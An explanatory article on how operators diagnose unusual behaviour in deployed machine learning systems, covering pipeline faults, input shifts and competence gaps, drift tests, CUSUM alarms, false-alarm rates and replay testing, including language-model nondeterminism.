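# How operators tell a malfunctioning deployed model from one meeting unusual inputs

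## Three explanations for odd behaviour in a deployed model

Fault diagnosis for deployed machine learning models means finding out why a model in use has begun to produce unusual outputs. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Banks use these models to score payments for fraud, hospitals use them to identify patients who are getting worse, and chatbots run on them. The organisation that runs the model (the operator) tests it before release and monitors it afterwards, mostly through summary figures such as the share of cases the model flags or the number of complaints.

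When one of those figures moves, something in the system may have broken, or the people using it may have changed in a way the model can or cannot handle. A broken part needs repair. If the users have changed, the operator may not need to do anything, or may need to have someone other than the model handle the new customers.

Ordinary software often makes a failure obvious by crashing or showing an error message. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning systems as failing silently, through wrong decisions. The study ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, most of them in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. One participant said it was easy enough to see a metric rise or fall, but the tricky part was that "they naturally go up or down".

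### What a deployed system contains

In everyday speech "the model" means whatever produces the answer. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a model more narrowly as its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, the computation that applies those weights to an input. A system contains one or more models plus an interface to the outside and the configuration that connects the parts. In a language model service, they count the weights as part of the model but exclude the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator supplies along with the user's text), any database from which the service looks up documents, and the temperature setting, which affects how the service picks each next word. Filters on inputs and outputs are a borderline case because some have trained weights of their own.

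When diagnosing odd behaviour, it helps to examine the whole deployed system, meaning the weights and everything around them that shapes the output, including serving software, hardware, settings, prompts, tools and the data pipeline. For systems that score records, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a data pipeline, a serving layer and an application, each usually run by a different team. The pipeline turns raw records into features, the input values that the model reads, and a parsing error there can make active customers look inactive. The serving layer fetches the features and runs the model, and it can time out or send traffic to the wrong version. The application converts scores into actions through thresholds and business rules. These rules are easy to overlook, though one bank employee in the paper's focus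 groups guessed that there were about a hundred times as many rules as models.

A model's outputs can change considerably while its weights stay the same. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced complaints about its coding assistant to a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that asked for shorter answers. All three changes were in the product around the model, and customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) had already listed data dependencies, configuration, and changes in the external world among the risks specific to machine learning systems.

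### Fault, handled shift or competence gap

A fault is a change or error inside the deployed system that makes its outputs worse on inputs it used to handle. Operators judge this against a reference period, an earlier stretch of operation with known, acceptable performance. A pipeline fault is a fault in how data are collected, joined or computed before they reach the model, so the data change even though the world they describe has not. Such faults are common. Data integrity problems were the dominant type of failure in the focus groups, coming up in six of the seven sessions, and one team took a few months to notice that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

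An input shift is a real change in what users send, or in the population the model scores, while the deployed system stays the same. Many input shifts do no damage. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, give a definition that separates the damaging ones. Write e₀ for the model's expected error on reference data and e₁, e₂, … for its expected error at successive moments in service. A shift is harmful if at some time t

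(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ) / t > e₀ + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses. Whether a shift counts as harmful therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how much extra error the operator will put up with. An average over all traffic can also stay inside the tolerance while one small group of users fares much worse.

The remaining explanation is a competence gap, meaning a kind of input that the model handles badly even though the system is working as built. The gap has existed since release, and an input shift exposes it by bringing in more of the cases the model never learned to handle.

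In this scheme, a deliberate attack made only through inputs is one kind of unusual input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, places attacks and misuse under security monitoring, separate from the question of whether the system still works as intended. That division makes sense for assigning staff, but diagnosis depends on whether the attacker has changed the deployed system. If the attacker has only sent inputs, the operator needs to know whether the model handles them, as with any other unusual input. If the attacker has got in and altered the prompt or a data table, the system has a fault.

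The explanations can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's caching bug was a fault, since sessions left idle for more than an hour had worked properly before the change. But it appeared only in those sessions, so it could look like trouble with unusual inputs. More than one explanation can also apply at once, as when a table join fails in the same week that a new group of customers arrives.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

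Statisticians describe input shifts with two quantities. Let X stand for an input and Y for its label, the correct answer or true outcome. P(X) is the mix of inputs, that is, how often each kind occurs. P(Y|X) is the relation of inputs to correct answers: given this input, how likely is each answer? Together they fix the joint distribution, which also splits the other way round:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

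*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses these two factorings to define the standard kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Different cases arrive, but any given case has the same right answer as before.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Fraud becomes more common, say, but each fraud looks the way frauds have always looked.
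- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. The same cases arrive and the right answers have changed. Late-night purchases of gift cards might once have been mostly honest and now be mostly theft.

The paper calls concept drift perhaps the hardest of these to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a model of this type tries to learn. It is also hard to detect, because the model computes its output from X alone. If P(X) has not changed, the distribution of outputs has not changed either, so a dashboard of outputs looks normal while the answers get worse.

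Covariate shift can still cause a model to fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, so the relation between images and correct answers hasn't changed, but the model may never have learned that relation for night images. The names for the shifts describe what changed in the world, not whether the model can handle it.

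Describing a pipeline fault requires one more symbol. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, write X for the true features of a case and X* for the recorded features, which are all the model receives. Their example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might drop because people are listening less, in which case P(X) has changed and more of them will cancel. It might also drop because mismatched identifiers have broken a join between two tables and the pipeline has filled the missing counts with zeros. In that case only P(X*|X), the distribution of recorded features given the true ones, has changed, and cancellations will not rise.

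The broken join can even look like concept drift. Subscribers with zero recorded activity used to be likely to leave, but now many of them are satisfied listeners with missing data, so P(Y|X*) has changed although P(Y|X) has not. Statistical drift tests can show that recorded data from two periods differ, but, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out, they reveal little about whether the cause is a parsing error or the time of year.

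### A fraud model that flags twice as many payments

A hypothetical payment-fraud model scores 100,000 transactions a day. In the reference period, it flags 2% of them, or 2,000 a day, and half of those are fraudulent. One Monday, it flags 4% of transactions, though the volume is unchanged.

One possibility is a fault in which a table join failed overnight and the pipeline set account age to zero for many customers. The model has learned that new accounts are risky, so it now flags people who have held an account for ten years. Fraud has not increased, so if all the additional flags fall on honest customers, about 1,000 of the day's 4,000 flags are correct.

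Alternatively, a sale has brought in many new customers who are riskier as a group. Their recorded account ages are low because their accounts are new. The model learned to handle this kind of covariate shift, and about 2,000 of the 4,000 flags are correct, the same proportion as before.

Another possibility is that customers have arrived from a country absent from the training data. Their addresses and shopping hours are unlike any in that data, so the model flags honest people. Perhaps 1,000 of the 4,000 flags are correct in this case too. The model may also be missing frauds that follow local patterns, which don't show up in the flag rate.

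The flag rate counts correct and mistaken flags together, so different mixes of the two can produce the same rate. Suppose a criminal gang triples the number of frauds but commits them in the same way, which is both a label shift and an attack. Correct flags rise from 1,000 to about 3,000 and mistaken ones stay near 1,000, so the flag rate is again 4%, and about three-quarters of the flags are correct. A gang that copied the habits of honest customers might leave the flag rate at 2%.

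This ambiguity arises in practice. An e-commerce team in the focus groups expected a positive rate of about 5% and took a jump to 20% as a sign of something wrong with either "our population" or "the model". That reading is sound, but it doesn't show which. The size of the change is also a poor guide. In the streaming paper, Leest and colleagues note that a failed join can blank out a whole group of columns with little effect on a model, while a short delay in refreshing one other feature can do substantial damage.

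Labels would help, but they take weeks to arrive, because fraud becomes certain only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback (the bank's reversal of a disputed payment). Even a full set of labels would only distinguish the sale from the other two explanations. The failed join and the unfamiliar country both yield about 1,000 correct flags in 4,000, so operators would see that the model is doing badly on these cases without knowing which of the two is the cause.

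The operator therefore needs different kinds of evidence. They can replay stored inputs through the current system and compare the outputs with those of an earlier version, inspect the pipeline, and have investigators quickly label a small sample.

The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Rollback, which returns all or part of the system to an earlier version, helps only if that version lacks the problem. It won't fix a join that failed because a supplier renamed an identifier, nor will it help with the new country, since the older model wasn't trained on data from there either. Retraining on data from a passing event, such as a sale, can backfire. One financial technology team told Leest and colleagues that it had often retrained on data from passing events, and that performance dropped when the patterns disappeared.

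The table gives the predictions for the fraud example. The replay column applies if the stored inputs are raw records that go through the join again. If the stored rows already had the account age filled in, replaying them would skip the broken step and show no change.

| Explanation | Old inputs sent again | Inspection of the pipeline | Labels for a sample | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault: a failed join sets account age to zero | Outputs differ from the earlier ones | Zero ages on accounts that other records show to be old | Most of the additional flags are wrong, chiefly where the age is falsely zero | Repair the join and rescore the affected payments; roll back if a recent release broke it |
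| Input shift the model handles: a sale brings riskier new customers | Outputs match | No errors; the low ages are real | About half of the flags are right, as before | Keep the model running and add staff to review flags; rollback does nothing |
| Competence gap: customers from a country absent from training | Outputs match | No errors; a country code with no history | Many wrong flags or missed frauds, concentrated in the new country | Send those payments to human reviewers or a simple rule, then retrain with labels from that country; rollback does nothing |

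## Setting alarms and working out how often they are false

Diagnosis usually begins when a monitored metric crosses a limit. The operator chooses both in advance, and these choices largely determine how many alerts will be false alarms, meaning alerts raised when there is neither a fault nor a harmful shift in the inputs.

### What operators can watch

Operators can check inputs before the model scores them. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar et al., 2022) set limits on column values, tracked the share of entries that weren't blank, and confirmed that every record had the expected columns and data types. How well such checks work depends on the limits chosen. In the fraud example, where a failed join filled account age with zeros, a check for blanks would have missed the fault because zero is a value. A limit on the share of accounts aged zero would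 have caught it the same morning.

Outputs, such as the fraud model's flag rate and average score, are available almost as fast. They can't reveal pure concept drift, where the right answers change but the inputs don't. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club by altering the outcomes and leaving the borrowers' data unchanged. The monitors, which tracked features, scores and the model's confidence, gave exactly the same readings as before.

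Operators most want to know the model's measured performance, but they have to wait for labels to measure it. Solozobov puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. But an engineer who had worked on recommender systems told Shankar and colleagues that feedback there is nearly immediate, because people either click on a suggestion or dismiss it. Another engineer had to wait at least two weeks and sometimes got no feedback at all.

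Complaints can arrive within hours, and they cover problems nobody thought to measure. But some errors draw complaints sooner than others. An honest customer whose payment the bank blocks will phone the same day, while the victim of a fraud the model missed may not notice until the next statement. Complaint counts also rise when a problem gets into the news, which matters a good deal for language models.

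### Two ways to measure a change

A two-sample test compares two sets of data, such as last month's payments and today's. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. This probability is the p-value, and the operator raises an alert when it falls below a chosen level, often 5% or 1%. For a numerical feature, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For a rate, the calculation is simpler:

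z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of cases, and p the rate in both sets combined.

Suppose the fraud model's flag rate moves from 2.0% one day to 2.2% the next, with 100,000 transactions on each day. The difference is 0.002 and its standard error is about 0.00064, so z is about 3.1. A gap that wide would occur by chance about once in 500 comparisons.

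Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a distribution has moved without asking whether chance could explain it. The analyst divides customers into k groups. If qⱼ is the share in group j when the bank built the model and Pⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ), summed over the k groups.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading, which goes back to a credit-scoring text by Lewis. Below 0.1 there is no substantial change, from 0.1 to 0.25 the change is small, and above that it is substantial. Other users draw the line at 0.2.

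Now let new customers rise from 10% to 20% of the fraud model's traffic. With two groups, new and established,

PSI = (0.20 − 0.10) ln(0.20/0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.069 + 0.012 ≈ 0.08.

The share of new customers has doubled, but by the customary reading of the PSI, nothing substantial has changed. The small change in the flag rate, which was significant on the z-test, has a PSI of about 0.0002. The same test on the share of new customers gives a z of about 63.

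The disagreement is mostly about sample size. With enough data, a significance test will detect even a tiny difference. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men in a sample of 100,000 goes from 50% to 50.5%, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%. They expect most practitioners to regard that change as trivial. The fixed PSI thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they don't account for how much the index varies by chance. With 100 customers in ten groups, roughly a third of samples from an unchanged population would exceed 0.1. With 100,000 customers, almost none would exceed even 0.001.

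PSI also becomes infinite when a group is present in one period and absent from the other. A single payment with a new country code would make it infinite, just as payments from ten thousand new customers would.

Whether a change counts as important also depends on the choice of index. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure based on effect sizes, which also leaves out sample size, and suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. The doubling of new customers scores 0.33 on this measure, well above that threshold, although another reasonable convention classes the same change as unimportant.

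Neither approach can show whether the change was real or whether it did any harm. If the failed join had reset enough account ages to raise the recorded share of new accounts from 10% to 20%, the PSI would be 0.08, the same as in the sale.

### What two-sample tests detect in practice

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the standard early experiment on these tests in *Failing Loudly*. They took two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), and altered the test images in ten ways. Some changes added noise or rotated the pictures, one removed examples of a single class, and one used adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to mislead the classifier. They varied how strong the change was, how many images it affected, and how many images the test could use, from 10 to 10,000.

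Images have too many pixels to compare directly with much success, so most of the methods first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's output probabilities. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000, while tests on the raw pixels detected 3%, 36% and 72%. The method is convenient for operators because they store the model's outputs anyway.

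The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of test. The best method detected just over half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small ones. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. A test on all of a fraud model's 100,000 daily payments is therefore unlikely to miss a broad change, but it could easily overlook a new country that contributes 50 of them.

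Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. The tests correctly detected a difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The tests even detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers had assumed to be random draws from the same source. The sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. An operator who treated every significant result as an incident would raise false alarms over harmless differences like these.

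These changes to image collections were artificial, and each test compared two fixed batches. Most operators have a continuous stream of data, which the researchers left as an open problem.

### Two hundred tests a day

Suppose the fraud team tests 200 features and outputs every day, each at the 1% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of no alerts on a given day is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The team will therefore get at least one false alert on about 87% of fault-free days, and an average of two per day.

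The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each test then raises an alert only when its p-value is below 0.01/200, or 0.00005, and the chance of any alert on a fault-free day drops back to about 1%. The correction remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as tests on features from the same data table usually do, though it is then stricter than necessary. Rabanser and colleagues used it because it allows for this dependence, and were surprised to find that many separate tests still did about as well as one test on all the dimensions together.

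The share of alarms that are real depends on how often faults occur, so a 1% false alarm rate doesn't mean that 99% of alarms are real. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in 60, and the stricter tests have a 70% chance of catching it and a 1% chance of raising an alarm on a fault-free day. A bank with 20 such models accumulates 6,000 days of operation in under a year. Of those days, 100 will have a fault and 5,900 won't. The tests will raise an alarm on 70 of the days with a fault and about 59 of the days without, so about 54% of alarms (70 of 129) will be real.

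Without the correction, the same bank of tests would raise false alarms on about 5,100 days. Even if these looser tests caught every fault, fewer than 2% of the days with an alarm would have a fault. The share of alarms that are false also rises when faults are rarer. If faults came on one day in 600, only about 10% of the days with an alarm would have a fault, even with the correction.

These figures are optimistic because the 1% level allows only for chance. Weekends, paydays and sales cause real changes in the data, which the tests will correctly detect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists the difficulty of telling seasonal variation and noise from real drift as one of the problems with monitoring. Comparing a Monday with earlier Mondays removes some of the seasonal variation, but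 it doesn't help with a sale that happens once a year.

The same arithmetic applies to systems that act on their own alarms. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a moderation system for toxic comments that updates its model when any one of seven measurements crosses its threshold. They chose this rule because the measurements cover different kinds of failure. But if each measurement had an independent 5% chance of crossing its threshold in an ordinary batch, 30% of ordinary batches would trigger an update. They describe the thresholds as settings for how much risk the operator will tolerate, which is a fair description of most alert thresholds.

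### Looking again every day

Even a single test can raise false alarms if the team runs it often enough, because a p-value's guarantee covers only one test at a time fixed in advance. If the team tests each day's data at the 1% level and the distribution never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45% within 60 days and 97% within a year. Retesting all the data collected so far also raises the chance of a false alarm, but more slowly. At the 5% level, ten evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

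Factories met this problem long before machine learning did. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed their usual level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here xₜ is today's reading, μ₀ is the average in the reference period, and k is an allowance that the operator subtracts each day so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The chart raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a threshold h. A second sum detects falls in the same way.

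Suppose the flag rate averages 2.0%, with an ordinary day-to-day standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and that k is 0.05 points and h is 0.48. If the daily readings over a week are 2.1, 2.2, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.2%, the running sum is 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55. It passes h on the seventh day and sets off the alarm. No reading was more than two standard deviations above average, so an alarm set at three would not have gone off that week.

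Engineers describe such charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. This should be long while nothing is wrong and short once something is. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a calculator for these charts, gives the typical slack as half a standard deviation, which suits quick detection of a one-standard-deviation shift. With h at about 4.77 standard deviations, as in the example, a two-sided chart produces one false alarm every 370 readings on average. Alerting on any single reading more than three standard deviations from the mean produces false alarms at the same rate. But after a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM takes about 10 readings to alert, while the single-reading rule takes about 44.

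Those numbers assume independent readings with a bell-shaped distribution, and they apply to only one chart. A team with 200 independent charts, each averaging 370 days between false alarms, would get a false alarm about every other day.

In medicine, *KAISEN* (2026) offers some evidence on the drawbacks of a stricter threshold. The researchers ran risk models for 16 diseases three times each and introduced a shift halfway through every run. The threshold is in multiples of the ordinary standard deviation.

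| Threshold | Shifts detected (of 48) | Median delay, in monitoring windows | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 0 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 1 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2 | 11 | 52 |

Doubling the threshold removed about four-fifths of the false alarms but lost three detections. That trade-off is worthwhile for most monitoring, although a delay of two windows could be a long time if patients are at risk. All 59 false alarms at the lowest threshold came from 11 of the 48 runs, so a hospital might do better to fix a few noisy monitors than to raise every threshold.

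Another way to reduce false alarms is to account for expected changes first. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on AI for medical imaging, uses routine details such as a patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the AI is to report a given finding. Its CUSUM then accumulates evidence that the odds of a positive report have doubled or halved relative to this estimate, so an influx of older patients, who have more findings, won't trigger an alarm. But the adjustment can also hide an influx of patients on whom the model does badly, if the model keeps reporting findings at the rate expected for their age.

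### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, and its settings only determine how long that takes on average. Statisticians have developed other tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Solozobov cites 2025 work by Timans and colleagues on this kind of monitoring, and some detectors designed to flag only harmful shift use the same approach.

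A team can build such a test as a series of fair bets. Suppose half of the fraud model's flags were wrong in the reference period, and an investigator now checks new flags one by one. The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for every wrong flag and by 0.5 for every right one. If half the flags are still wrong, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 100 is then at most 1 in 100. This limit holds even if the team looks at the score after every flag, for years, and stops whenever it likes.

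If the failed join has raised the share of wrong flags to three-quarters, the score will reach 100 after an average of about 35 checked flags.

The betting score is closely related to a CUSUM. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient survived an operation, *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a CUSUM that adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) when the event happens and ln[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)] when it doesn't, where θ₀ is the normal rate of the event and θ₁ is the rate to detect. With rates of one-half and three-quarters, those are the logarithms of 1.5 and 0.5. Unlike the betting score, a CUSUM never goes below zero. The betting score can fall a long way while nothing is wrong, so after 100 uneventful flags a new fault would take about 145 more to detect, instead of 35. Teams can restart the score from time to time, but every restart adds another chance of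 a false alarm. A CUSUM with a long run length is often more practical for a service that runs indefinitely, while the betting test suits a bounded question, such as whether last night's release made things worse.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms take up staff time, and after enough of them the staff stop responding. In Shankar and colleagues' interviews with 18 machine learning engineers, the most common complaint about data monitoring was alerts raised while the model was performing adequately. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and ignored most of them. Another said that the team dreaded on-call shifts, and that new members found their first so alarming that each rotation paired a novice with someone experienced. Some teams had silenced alerts and risked missing a real drop in performance. One engineer said that "no one knows how to set those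 predicate values", and none of those interviewed had found settings that caught the real problems without flooding the team with alerts.

The difficulty has persisted since 2022. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, who again described false alarms as extra work and alert thresholds as hard to set. Only about a third of them answered the question about difficulties, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. When asked how long they took to find and fix a problem, 40% said three days or more. Getting an alert an hour sooner helps a team that slow very little, and false alarms hurt it a good deal if investigating them adds to the delay.

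There is less evidence on what works. Naveed and colleagues (2026) counted 15 sources that reported trouble with thresholds and alert quality. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, and only nine had tested theirs in live production. Vendors' claims to have reduced alert fatigue therefore deserve some caution. The arithmetic of run lengths and base rates is more reliable, and a team can check it against its own records.

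### Which alerts should wake someone

An alert should wake an engineer only if waiting until morning would do real damage and the engineer can do something about it that night. A doubled flag rate at the fraud desk qualifies, because the bank may be turning away honest customers every hour. A stopped data feed or a jump in accounts aged zero also qualifies. These conditions are also fairly unambiguous, which keeps false alarms down. A PSI of 0.12 on one feature doesn't qualify, because nothing may be wrong, and if something is, the engineer would need the daytime staff to find out what.

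It helps to work backwards from the number of false wake-ups the team will accept. If the limit is one every two months and ten signals can wake someone, each signal needs an average run length of about 600 days. A signal that can't meet this without missing serious faults should go to a queue for the next working day. Many of the engineers in Shankar's study already kept a prioritized queue like this because they had more tickets than they could handle promptly. The remaining signals can go to a log that people read only when they have a reason to.

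Some operators combine signals and respond in stages. Solozobov proposes a severity score that rises as more monitors cross their thresholds, with responses ranging from extra manual review to full rollback. This is sensible, but the monitors don't provide independent evidence. A broken column or a sale can shift a feature, the model's scores and the flag rate all at once. In the Lending Club data, ordinary change over 11 years also pushed the severity score to its maximum in the later periods, because every period was compared with the same early data. Using a more recent reference period would avoid this, but a slow fault that lasted long enough might then be treated as normal.

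Teams also need to revisit which alerts wake someone and which are only logged. One engineer in the interviews described an internal tool that recorded how often staff acted on each alert. It might show that an alert had fired 1,000 times and that staff had ignored it 45% of the time. That alert is a poor reason to wake anyone, but it is worth keeping because staff acted on it more than half the time. Logged alerts are most useful after another alert has gone off. If the flag rate doubles at 9 a.m. and the log shows a jump in account ages of zero at 2 a.m., the engineer knows to look first at whatever ran overnight.

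## First check: send the system inputs it has already answered

Replaying stored inputs from the reference period is a good first check after an alarm because it holds the inputs fixed. If the current system's outputs differ from an earlier version's by more than ordinary variation, the difference must come from the system. If the outputs match, the system still handles those inputs as it did before, and the operator can examine what users are now sending.

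A release that corrects a mistake also changes outputs, so an operator who finds a difference still has to check whether the new outputs are worse. The bank can check this with old inputs because it already knows which of last spring's payments were fraudulent.

### Replaying the fraud model's payments

Suppose the fraud team takes a random sample of 10,000 payments from a Monday in the reference period, 200 of which the system flagged at the time. They might add cases from any group involved in the alarm, such as customers with new accounts, because a random sample could contain too few of them to reveal a fault that affects only that group.

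The team then runs the previous version on the sample twice. Nothing changes between the two runs, so any disagreement between them is ordinary variation. There may be none, because a fraud model normally does the same arithmetic every time. Next the team runs the current version. If it flags 400 payments instead of 200, something in the system has changed, and the team can look for what the additional 200 have in common.

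It also helps to compare the old version's current outputs with its stored ones. If they no longer match, the cause is probably something both versions share, such as a data table or the servers, and rolling back the model alone won't help.

The team needs to start from the raw transactions, because stored features already contain the correct account ages and would hide the failed join.

The result also depends on which copy of the account table the pipeline uses. If a new release broke the join, the fault will appear with any copy. But if a supplier renamed an identifier in the table, the join will still work with a saved copy, which has the old name. The table below shows how the present system's outputs would compare with the stored ones.

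| What the team sends again | A release broke the join | A supplier renamed the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stored features, with account age already filled in | Match | Match |
| Raw transactions and a saved copy of the account table | Differ | Match |
| Raw transactions and today's account table | Differ | Differ |

Running all three takes little more work than running one, and the pattern of results narrows down where the fault is. Today's table introduces a difference of its own, because every account is older than it was on the day of the payment, but choosing recent payments keeps that difference small.

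For a language model service, the stored input has to include everything sent with the user's text: the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents, tool results and settings. Replaying single prompts would have missed Anthropic's caching bug, which appeared only in idle sessions. A replay can also miss a fault that affects only some servers, or only busy ones, which is one reason internal tests have failed to reproduce problems that users reported. If the outputs match, operators can rule out a malfunction only under the conditions the replay reproduced.

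### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Ordinary variation is much larger in language models than in fraud models, partly by design. A language model gives a score zᵢ to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one). The service then picks the next token at random, with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score takes all the probability. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt should therefore always produce the same answer.

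In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero. The AI company Thinking Machines investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its researchers asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and the other eight said New York City.

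Differences between answers to the same input start with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits would store 1,230 + 23.4 as 1,250. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU (graphics chip) routines divide up their sums differently depending on the batch's size, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

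The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work does not fully explain why a model can give different outputs for the same input, though many engineers had thought it did. Thinking Machines showed this by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and getting identical results each time.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could significantly change a model's answers. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a small early difference can change the steps that follow. An operator who replays prompts on a spare machine of a different type may therefore mistake a difference caused by the hardware for a malfunction in the model.

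Thinking Machines also wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the improved version. The slowdown is often acceptable for a replay, since any difference between two versions is then real. However, these routines replace the ones used in production, so the test would miss a fault in the production routines.

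### Repeated tries

A model that got a question right last month and gets it wrong today may simply be inconsistent on that question. To measure how common this is in current models, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They asked 18 models each question six times.

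The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with c correct answers in n tries, the chance that k tries drawn from those n are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question answered correctly five times out of six scores 5/15, or one-third, when k is 4. Multiplying the scores of the four questions gives the score for the family. On this measure the top five models averaged 86%, and Claude Opus 5.5, which got 91% on single tries, scored 63%. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

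Questions that the model answers inconsistently produce false evidence of a fault. If a model answers a question correctly five times in six, there is about a 14% chance that it will be right in the first run and wrong in the second, even if the system hasn't changed. Operators can run the old version twice to see how many such reversals to expect.

Running each input several times can also expose a fault that a lenient score would hide. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with its reasoning effort set to high and then to low. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries stayed close to 100%, but the chance of 16 correct answers fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Nearly all of the decline was outside the vision questions. The score on mathematical and algorithmic questions dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%, while the score on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. With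 a model like this, a replay made up of image questions could easily miss a lower reasoning default like the one in Anthropic's coding assistant.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a model used to answer 80% of questions correctly and the operator wants to detect a fall to 77%. If the two versions answer different questions, the number of answers needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

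where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With these accuracies, n is about 2,900 per version. Detecting a fall of one point instead of three would take about 26,000.

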